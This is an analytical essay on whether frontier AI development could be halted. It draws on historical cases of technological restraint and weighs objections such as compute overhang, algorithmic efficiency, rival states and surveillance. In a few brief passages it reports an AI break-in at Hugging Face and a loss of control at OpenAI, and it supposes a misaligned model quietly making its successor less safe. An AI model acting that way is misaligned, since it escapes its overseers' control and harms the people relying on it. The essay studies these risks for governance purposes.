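A company like Anthropic or OpenAI could no longer hide its existence or the general purpose of its work. It employs thousands of people, satellites can photograph its data centres, and a listed company must tell investors about matters that could affect its shares, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. A government could hide more by classifying the work, though it would still need chips, electricity and skilled staff.

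Methods and capabilities are easier to conceal. Large companies keep trade secrets from the public, and many employees see only part of the work. Contracts can also discourage people from speaking. Saunders says that departing OpenAI employees risked losing vested shares worth millions of dollars unless they agreed not to criticise the company. OpenAI had not told current staff about these agreements, and took steps to undo them only after they became public and people inside and outside the company objected.

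In 2026, the public knew that Anthropic was withholding Mythos from release and that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so neither was a fully secret project. But outsiders depended largely on the companies to learn what the models could do, and a developer can still use a model it withholds. A withheld model can therefore have some of the dangers of a secret one.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why tests before release are not enough. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. An AI system can cause harm while still inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in later showed. A misaligned model that helps with AI research could also make its successor less safe before anyone outside has tested either model.

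The gap between internal and public models also matters more as progress speeds up. Forethought fears that automated AI research could turn a months-long delay in public release into an enormous difference in power.

Independent evaluators with employee-like access could study internal models without publishing the methods behind them. This is close to the partial openness that Bostrom recommends. The evaluators' value as a check on power depends on whom they may tell. If they may report only to the company's leaders, they can help find technical mistakes but cannot warn anyone else that those leaders are misusing a model.

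## Have people ever held back a technology they were able to build?

People have delayed or given up many technologies that were possible and useful, so some people are wrong to dismiss every proposal for a halt on the grounds that nobody can ever stop such a technology. It is harder to say how often restraint works when a technology is as valuable as AGI might be.

### How common restraint is

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that people often hold back technologies they could build. She lists valuable technologies that she guesses people have pursued far more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. For example, she says that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to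 the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year.

Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She adds that if a superintelligence would destroy its makers, they have no economic reason to build it and would do so only by mistake. This argument works only if the makers believe in the danger.

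Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, draws similar conclusions from military and industrial history in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons nobody built. They also tend to assume that an abandoned weapon would never have worked.

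Both lists consist only of technologies that somebody held back or neglected, so they cannot be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need further analysis. Even if all 160 were successes, the success rate would be 80% if there had been 200 attempts at restraint, but 8% if there had been 2,000.

Some of the cases are not really restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. In other cases, only one country held back. Italy banned nuclear power while France built many reactors, and a halt to AGI in one country would not stop other countries from developing it.

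AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter rule. It looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three studies, one of them on geoengineering. Cooling the planet artificially might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion, yet nobody has done it. But most of the benefit would go to the world at large, so any one country or company may be much less tempted. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt the project's cases, and expects companies to find it easier to profit from AI.

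*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, offers a counterexample. It looks for earlier technologies that could greatly increase economic output, and finds the closest comparisons in farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England tried and failed to stop those machines from spreading abroad. Samuel Slater memorised the design of English cotton-spinning machinery and took it to America in 1789. But England was trying to keep a profitable technology to itself and never stopped using it, so its failure is better evidence against relying on export controls than against a halt that every country joins.

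### Recombinant DNA

By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so the new DNA might spread.

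According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed this voluntary moratorium. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume under strict precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in July 1976. For riskier experiments, researchers had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

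*Trust in Science* reports that Philippe Kourilsky, a participant at Asilomar, wondered how anyone could measure the danger without running experiments that might be dangerous themselves. Biologists could reduce the risk by using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive an escape. AI developers face the same problem but have no proven equivalent for testing a capable model.

The best-known breach came in early 1977, when researchers at the University of California in San Francisco tried to clone the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. This broke the guidelines, not the earlier moratorium. The researchers destroyed the bacteria, and the head of the laboratory discussed the matter with an NIH official. The public learned of it months later, after a journalist from *Science* enquired. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that scientists were asking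 how the group had worked so fast when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments.

The moratorium was short and did little to hold back research. Berg and colleagues had accepted that scientists might postpone or abandon some worthwhile experiments. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned at an earlier meeting that precautions would use up grants and delay progress against cancer, and that researchers should accept some risk. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) writes that scientists had since run hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The moratorium shows that scientists can stop when they are unsure of a danger, but it doesn't show that stopping prevented a disaster.

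Most of the scientists who paused their recombinant DNA research were academics, and the NIH could withdraw funding from most of their projects. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium, but Genentech, the first company to build a business on it, was not founded until 1976. Berg doubts that the same approach would work for later controversies, partly because they often involve economic self-interest. The 2023 open letter asked AI companies to pause for about as long, and none agreed.

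### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, a decision Joy later used as his precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

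The Soviet Union joined the treaty and expanded its weapons programme anyway. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to make medicines and vaccines but also developed weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. At its height, it employed tens of thousands of people. Korzekwa considers Soviet research on biological weapons the best example of a government secretly doing something that most people think is wrong.

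An accident and defectors exposed the secret programme. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992, about 17 years after the treaty took effect.

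The United States gave up fairly little by renouncing germ weapons, because it had nuclear weapons and considered germ weapons too slow and unpredictable to be very useful. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet germ weapons agency Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so nobody could easily prove him wrong. The treaty may still have discouraged other countries, but it did not stop the Soviet Union.

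### Nuclear weapons

In 1946, the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the two governments never agreed.

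*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn from this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe see the years just after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Amodei's plan to coordinate with China while keeping democracies ahead is open to the same objection.

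The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons on condition that they negotiated towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, accepted international inspections and received access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and a tenth, South Africa, built six bombs and then dismantled them.

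Some members broke the treaty. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors discovered how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992, inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan built their weapons without ever joining.

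Countries without nuclear weapons gave up a powerful deterrent, although many had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Enforcement can also be difficult. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have not yet succeeded. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without agreement later that year.

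*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is backed by inspections, among the strongest precedents for enforceable limits on AI. But the treaty came more than 20 years after the first bomb and was designed to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, not their invention. A similar treaty for AGI might leave the United States and China with AGI and stop everyone else. That could reduce the number of competing projects, but it would not delay AGI until it was safe.

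### Editing the human genome

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, developed in 2012, made it much easier to change the DNA of human embryos. A person born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on to their children. An international summit in December 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to create such babies until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad consensus in society that it was appropriate. These conditions closely resemble those in the Statement on Superintelligence.

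The first known breach came within three years. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child was born later. In November 2018, a journalist found records of the trial in a Chinese register, and He then announced the twins' births. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but had not warned the public. In 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

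Restraint continued after He Jiankui's breach. Scientists condemned him, China tightened its laws, and more than 70 countries prohibit the practice. Grace finds it notable that many countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. But countries have given up little so far by holding back. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid doing so by testing their embryos, and a country that tried to create more capable people would have to wait decades for them to grow up.

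Informal restraint can also collapse quickly. Korzekwa reports that climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold.

### How AGI compares

The table rates AGI and the four cases on factors that seem to affect whether restraint lasts. The ratings are rough judgements, and people disagree about several of the AGI ratings.

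| Factor | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Heritable genome editing | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic value | Large, but years away | Almost none | Little, apart from civilian nuclear power | Small so far | Enormous; weaker systems already earn billions |
| Military value | Little at the time | Limited for states with nuclear weapons | Very high | Little | Perhaps decisive |
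| Capable actors | Many laboratories | Many states | Ten states have succeeded | Many laboratories | A few companies now, probably more later |
| Visibility | Low, but a small field | Low | Fairly high | Low until a birth | High for large data centres, low for research |
| Agreement on the danger | Enough for a pause | Wide | Wide | Wide | Divided |
| Is one violation enough for disaster? | Feared, but apparently not | Possibly, if a contagious disease escaped | Not usually | No | Possibly |

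Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent to AGI in military value and in the equipment they require. In both cases, rival powers fear being second, and a project needs scarce materials and large facilities. Countries still held back from building nuclear weapons, even though the bomb had already won a war. But a bomb project earns nothing until the bomb is finished, while AI companies can sell each model on the way to AGI. Maas lists several features that helped earlier restraint and are weaker or missing in AI, including a long development without profitable products and strong public aversion.

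Asilomar is the closest precedent to the AI case in who acted and why, because researchers stopped their own work before anyone knew how dangerous it was. Many of the AI researchers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have similar worries but work for competing companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The voluntary delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are partial exceptions to this pattern.

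Through Biopreparat, the Soviet Union hid a huge banned biological weapons programme inside institutes that looked civilian. This is the closest precedent for how a state might hide a banned training run in an ordinary data centre. Modern methods of detecting large AI projects are better than anything the Biological Weapons Convention provided, but they would be less effective at revealing banned research on algorithms.

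The biggest difference between AI and earlier technologies may be how much one violation matters. Korzekwa points out that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount people built. Two nuclear power plants, for example, produce about twice the waste of one, whereas a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world. Of the 31 to 38 countries that Maas counts as having started or considered a nuclear weapons programme, ten built the weapons. That is a considerable success for non-proliferation, but the same record would be a complete failure for a ban on an AI that could kill everyone.

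Such a ban also becomes much harder to keep as more developers become able to break it. Suppose each capable developer has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the ban within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one breaks it is 18 per cent with ten such developers and 64 per cent with 50.

The four cases show that people sometimes hold back a technology, but they don't show that people would hold back AGI. None of them combines large profits before the technology is finished, a possible decisive military advantage and the possibility that one violation ruins everyone. The failures don't show that halting AGI is hopeless either, since a halt would not have to last forever. The recombinant DNA moratorium had to last only until scientists agreed on precautions, which took seven months. A halt to AGI would have to last until safety research was ready, and nobody knows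 how long that would take.

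## Could a pause make things worse?

Some people who take the dangers of AGI seriously still oppose a halt, because they expect it to do more harm than good. In an early example, *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would deprive safety researchers of new models to study, make later progress more sudden, and push development into illegal laboratories and less careful countries. Belrose also opposed a worldwide pause, arguing that the power needed to enforce it could lead to a permanent tyranny.

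Belrose distinguishes the pause campaigners would design from the one governments would probably adopt. This distinction matters for most of the objections because several of the harms depend on details such as whether chip factories keep running.

### Stored-up computing power

Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years but let factories keep making AI chips. Developers use the new chips to serve customers, and when the ban ends they can switch all those chips to training. The first models after the ban might then be far more capable than the last ones before it. Without a ban, developers would have trained several models in between, and could have found and fixed faults in each. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps like this.

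The stored-up hardware is often called an overhang. Belrose estimated its size from the computing power that a given sum buys, which doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. The overhang grows much faster if companies also keep buying more chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, which makes it 16 times as large after two years.

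Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. The AI Futures Project expects this period to last 18 months at full speed. If a laboratory stopped capability research for a year at the start and then went back to spending half its computing power on it, in Gan's model it would make the same progress in about 11 months. The pause would delay the final system by only about five months, and people would have less time to react to each advance.

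But the same growth in computing power can make a pause more useful. After a year's wait, the laboratory in Gan's model needs only an eighth of its computing power to develop at the original speed, so it can use the rest for safety research. The accumulated chips are therefore dangerous mainly if nobody limits the speed of development after the pause. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage to lift the pause gradually, because they would be under pressure to end it quickly as other countries caught up.

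A halt on chip production would address the problem more directly. Under the hardwired pause, states would also phase out the old training chips so that, as Eichengreen and colleagues put it, "they could not be used to fuel a renewed AI race." Developers would end the pause with fewer training chips than they had at the start, and the time factories needed to rebuild the stock would slow the restart.

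Even this would not freeze capabilities completely. A model does better when it can try many approaches to a problem and check its own answers, and improved inference chips make that cheaper. *The Closing Window* concludes that if running a model for longer can make it dangerous, governments may have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

Belrose also assumes that progress would be gradual without a pause, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. This assumption was more convincing in 2023 than it is now that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI in research. If progress is about to become sudden anyway, the choice is between a jump soon and one later, after more safety research.

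The overhang is a stronger objection to a short pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports on a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. The organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run. The companies could therefore obey the pause, lose little time and then train on better hardware.

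### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models every year. *The Closing Window* puts the yearly reduction at anywhere from 3 to 60 times, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), Ho (2026) and Scher (2025). If a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after five years an equally capable model takes

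10^26 / *g*^5 FLOP.

The table works this out for three rates within the range, using the same chips as the earlier calculations.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after five years | Hardware needed then | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 8,000 chips for a year | Never |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10^23 | 33 chips for a year | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 chip for a year | 2.6 years |
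| 16 times | 9.5 × 10^19 | 1 chip for less than three days | 1.7 years |

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban this training run today, since it uses 100 times the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to produce the same model fell by a factor of 3 each year, the run would drop below the limit in a little over four years. After five years, somebody could train the model in about two years on the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities. If the compute fell by a factor of 16 each year, the run would after five years be too small to need approval.

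The bottom row is an extrapolation and may be badly wrong. A halt would probably slow the search for better methods, because researchers test new methods partly by training large models. A trend among rich laboratories also may not continue until a single chip is enough. But AI systems could speed up the search, using the chips a halt leaves running.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit as methods improve, but a lower limit would affect more universities and small companies and require inspectors to find ever smaller clusters. Governments could also restrict the research itself. *The Closing Window* argues that this would probably be necessary to restrain progress for more than a few months. It proposes regular interviews with the researchers who can advance the frontier, a group that is still fairly small. Interviews would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

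*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests reviewing the data developers use for training, to catch banned improvements. But a state could do forbidden research on a small hidden cluster and use the results on a large, declared one. Restrictions could also slow safety work. Belrose expects officials to check safety projects for anything that might improve capabilities, much as regulators check new drugs.

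A limit that weakens still delays AGI while it lasts, but it does more harm if chips have accumulated in the meantime. If each year computing power quadruples and methods become three times as efficient, developers who resume after two years can train as if they had 16 × 9 = 144 times as much computing power as before. Halting chip production removes the factor of 16, but only limits on research can reduce the factor of 9.

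### Handing the lead to rivals

If the United States paused alone, China would continue, and it is only a short distance behind. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead and expects its closest rival to need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Finke similarly puts the lead at seven months, but Scher and colleagues estimate that catching up would take only about six. A year-long American pause would therefore use up most or all of the lead.

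Many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese companies. If American companies paused, a Chinese company that caught up could publish its model's weights, giving everyone the same capabilities. It would be almost impossible to withdraw the model afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but *The Closing Window* points out that the finished model can run on a few.

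Belrose expects other harms from a partial pause. The least careful researchers would join laboratories in other countries, perhaps working remotely, and governments that hadn't joined the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. Developers in participating countries could secretly train models on rented foreign hardware. Anthropic made a similar point about companies in its June 2026 report, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted by the National University of Singapore).

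How much harm a pause does by helping rivals catch up depends on whether those rivals are less careful. A laboratory that breaks the law probably is, but this is less obvious for Chinese companies in general. The worst known loss of control happened at OpenAI, one of the American companies whose lead a pause would endanger.

A slowdown would give up less of the American lead over China than a full stop. Amodei writes, in an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". With a seven-month lead and both countries moving at the same speed, American companies that slowed by a quarter would lose three months of the lead each year, so it would last more than two years. At half speed, it would last about 14 months. If AI has sped up American research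 more than Chinese research, a modest slowdown might not reduce the lead at all.

A short lead also limits how much a national pause can improve safety. Gan asks whether a laboratory can keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling while reaching each level of capability no more than a year late. In the main scenario, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. That would take about 17 months even if all computing power went to safety, and the laboratory has only 30 months for both this research and developing the model. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The United States could then give up its whole lead and still end up with a dangerous AI.

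The objection is much weaker against a joint pause, provided other capable countries join as well. Holliday suggests in Nautilus that a temporary American pause might interest China in joining. The United States could pause for three months and resume if China did not respond, which would set it back much less than an open-ended pause.

### Surveillance, concentrated power and incumbents

Belrose fears that a worldwide pause would require a global government, which might become tyrannical and impossible to remove. Arms control offers some evidence that a pause would not require such a government. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites without a world government, despite their deep distrust of each other.

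The more hardware a dangerous project needs, the fewer people the authorities would have to watch. As long as frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on a few companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a plan to put American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading laboratories, where the inspectors could read internal messages, work logs and code but not change anything. This would be extremely intrusive for the laboratories' staff but would barely affect anyone else.

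Some verification proposals involve scanning everything people type into AI models, which would affect ordinary users as well. If one chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors might have to search homes and offices. The threat to civil liberties grows as training methods improve, so a government that restricts research early may need less surveillance later.

The monitoring systems could also concentrate power. *The Closing Window* recommends that new chips work only if their location can be verified, and that states limit how much small buyers can purchase directly, so that they rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Both measures would make chips easier to track. But whoever controlled the location checks might be able to shut down a political opponent's computers, and small companies would depend on a few large ones.

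Continued development could also lead to tyranny, which Scher and colleagues consider the greater danger. Nobody has good estimates of either risk. A pause is more worrying if there is no clear way to end it, because its emergency powers could last indefinitely. The National University of Singapore commentary criticizes Anthropic's June report for not specifying what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

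Others suspect leading companies want a pause to protect themselves. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* reports that people in the industry and the White House have accused Anthropic of using safety as a pretext to slow its rivals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion only days before it called for a pause in June.

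A self-interested company can still be right about the danger, so it is better to judge a pause by its design than by its supporters' motives. If the limit is set at the level of today's best models, competitors can catch up and the leaders lose their advantage. If the limit is much lower, such as 10^24 FLOP, the leaders can keep selling their existing models while nobody else may legally train one as good. Governments would then have to regulate prices and access, or make the leading companies share their models.

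### When to use a limited delay

A country that can pause development for only one year has to decide when to do it. One argument for pausing later is that stronger models give safety researchers more to study and can do more of the research themselves. But a late pause may come after the dangerous part of development has begun.

Gan compares possible starting dates for a 12-month pause during the 18 months after AI fully automates software engineering. During the pause, the laboratory moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research, then resumes development at its original speed. Without the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The table shows how the best starting date changes if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if some early findings stop being useful.

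| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
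| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only when both changes happen together, and then by just three more points. But in a simpler version of the model, a pause that begins after about month 16 raises the risk, because by then the laboratory is already running a dangerous AI and little development remains for safety research to protect.

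These results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements and on Gan's assumption that three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, after capability passes the halfway point. They also exclude the period before AI automates software engineering, so they do not show that pausing today is better than pausing at that point. In the model, the starting system adds very little risk during a pause. Pausing even earlier would therefore reduce that risk only slightly, and safety researchers would have weaker models to work with.

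The difficulty of enforcing a late pause is a better reason to pause earlier. *AI breakout time* argues that each new model speeds up work on the next, so going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous system takes less time than going from 60 to 80. A country that broke a late pause would therefore have less work left to do and better models to help with it. A model that can automate AI research is also very hard to get rid of, because no developer can prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. And *The Closing Window* warns that nobody has a reliable way to recognise the point of no return in advance.

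By late 2026 the choice between the two dates has narrowed, because AI already speeds up its own development. The weak judgement of current models suggests that some time remains, but anyone who plans to pause at the last safe moment could easily miss it.

### Which pauses the objections rule out

A pause could let rivals get ahead if only one country pauses, or if a joint pause leaves out capable developers. If training chips accumulate during a pause that then ends abruptly, as a brief pause probably would, developers could put the stored-up computing power to use all at once. Whether a pause protects incumbents depends on where governments set the limit and how they regulate the companies that already have strong models.

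Better algorithms are a problem for any pause of more than a few years, however many countries join. Governments can offset them for a time by lowering limits, restricting research or monitoring more people, but each of these measures gives governments more power. Belrose's fear of tyranny is therefore much more persuasive against a halt of decades than against one of two or three years. A shorter halt avoids most of that danger, but it also gives safety researchers less time, and it still gives up the lives AGI might have saved and the growth it might have brought by arriving sooner.
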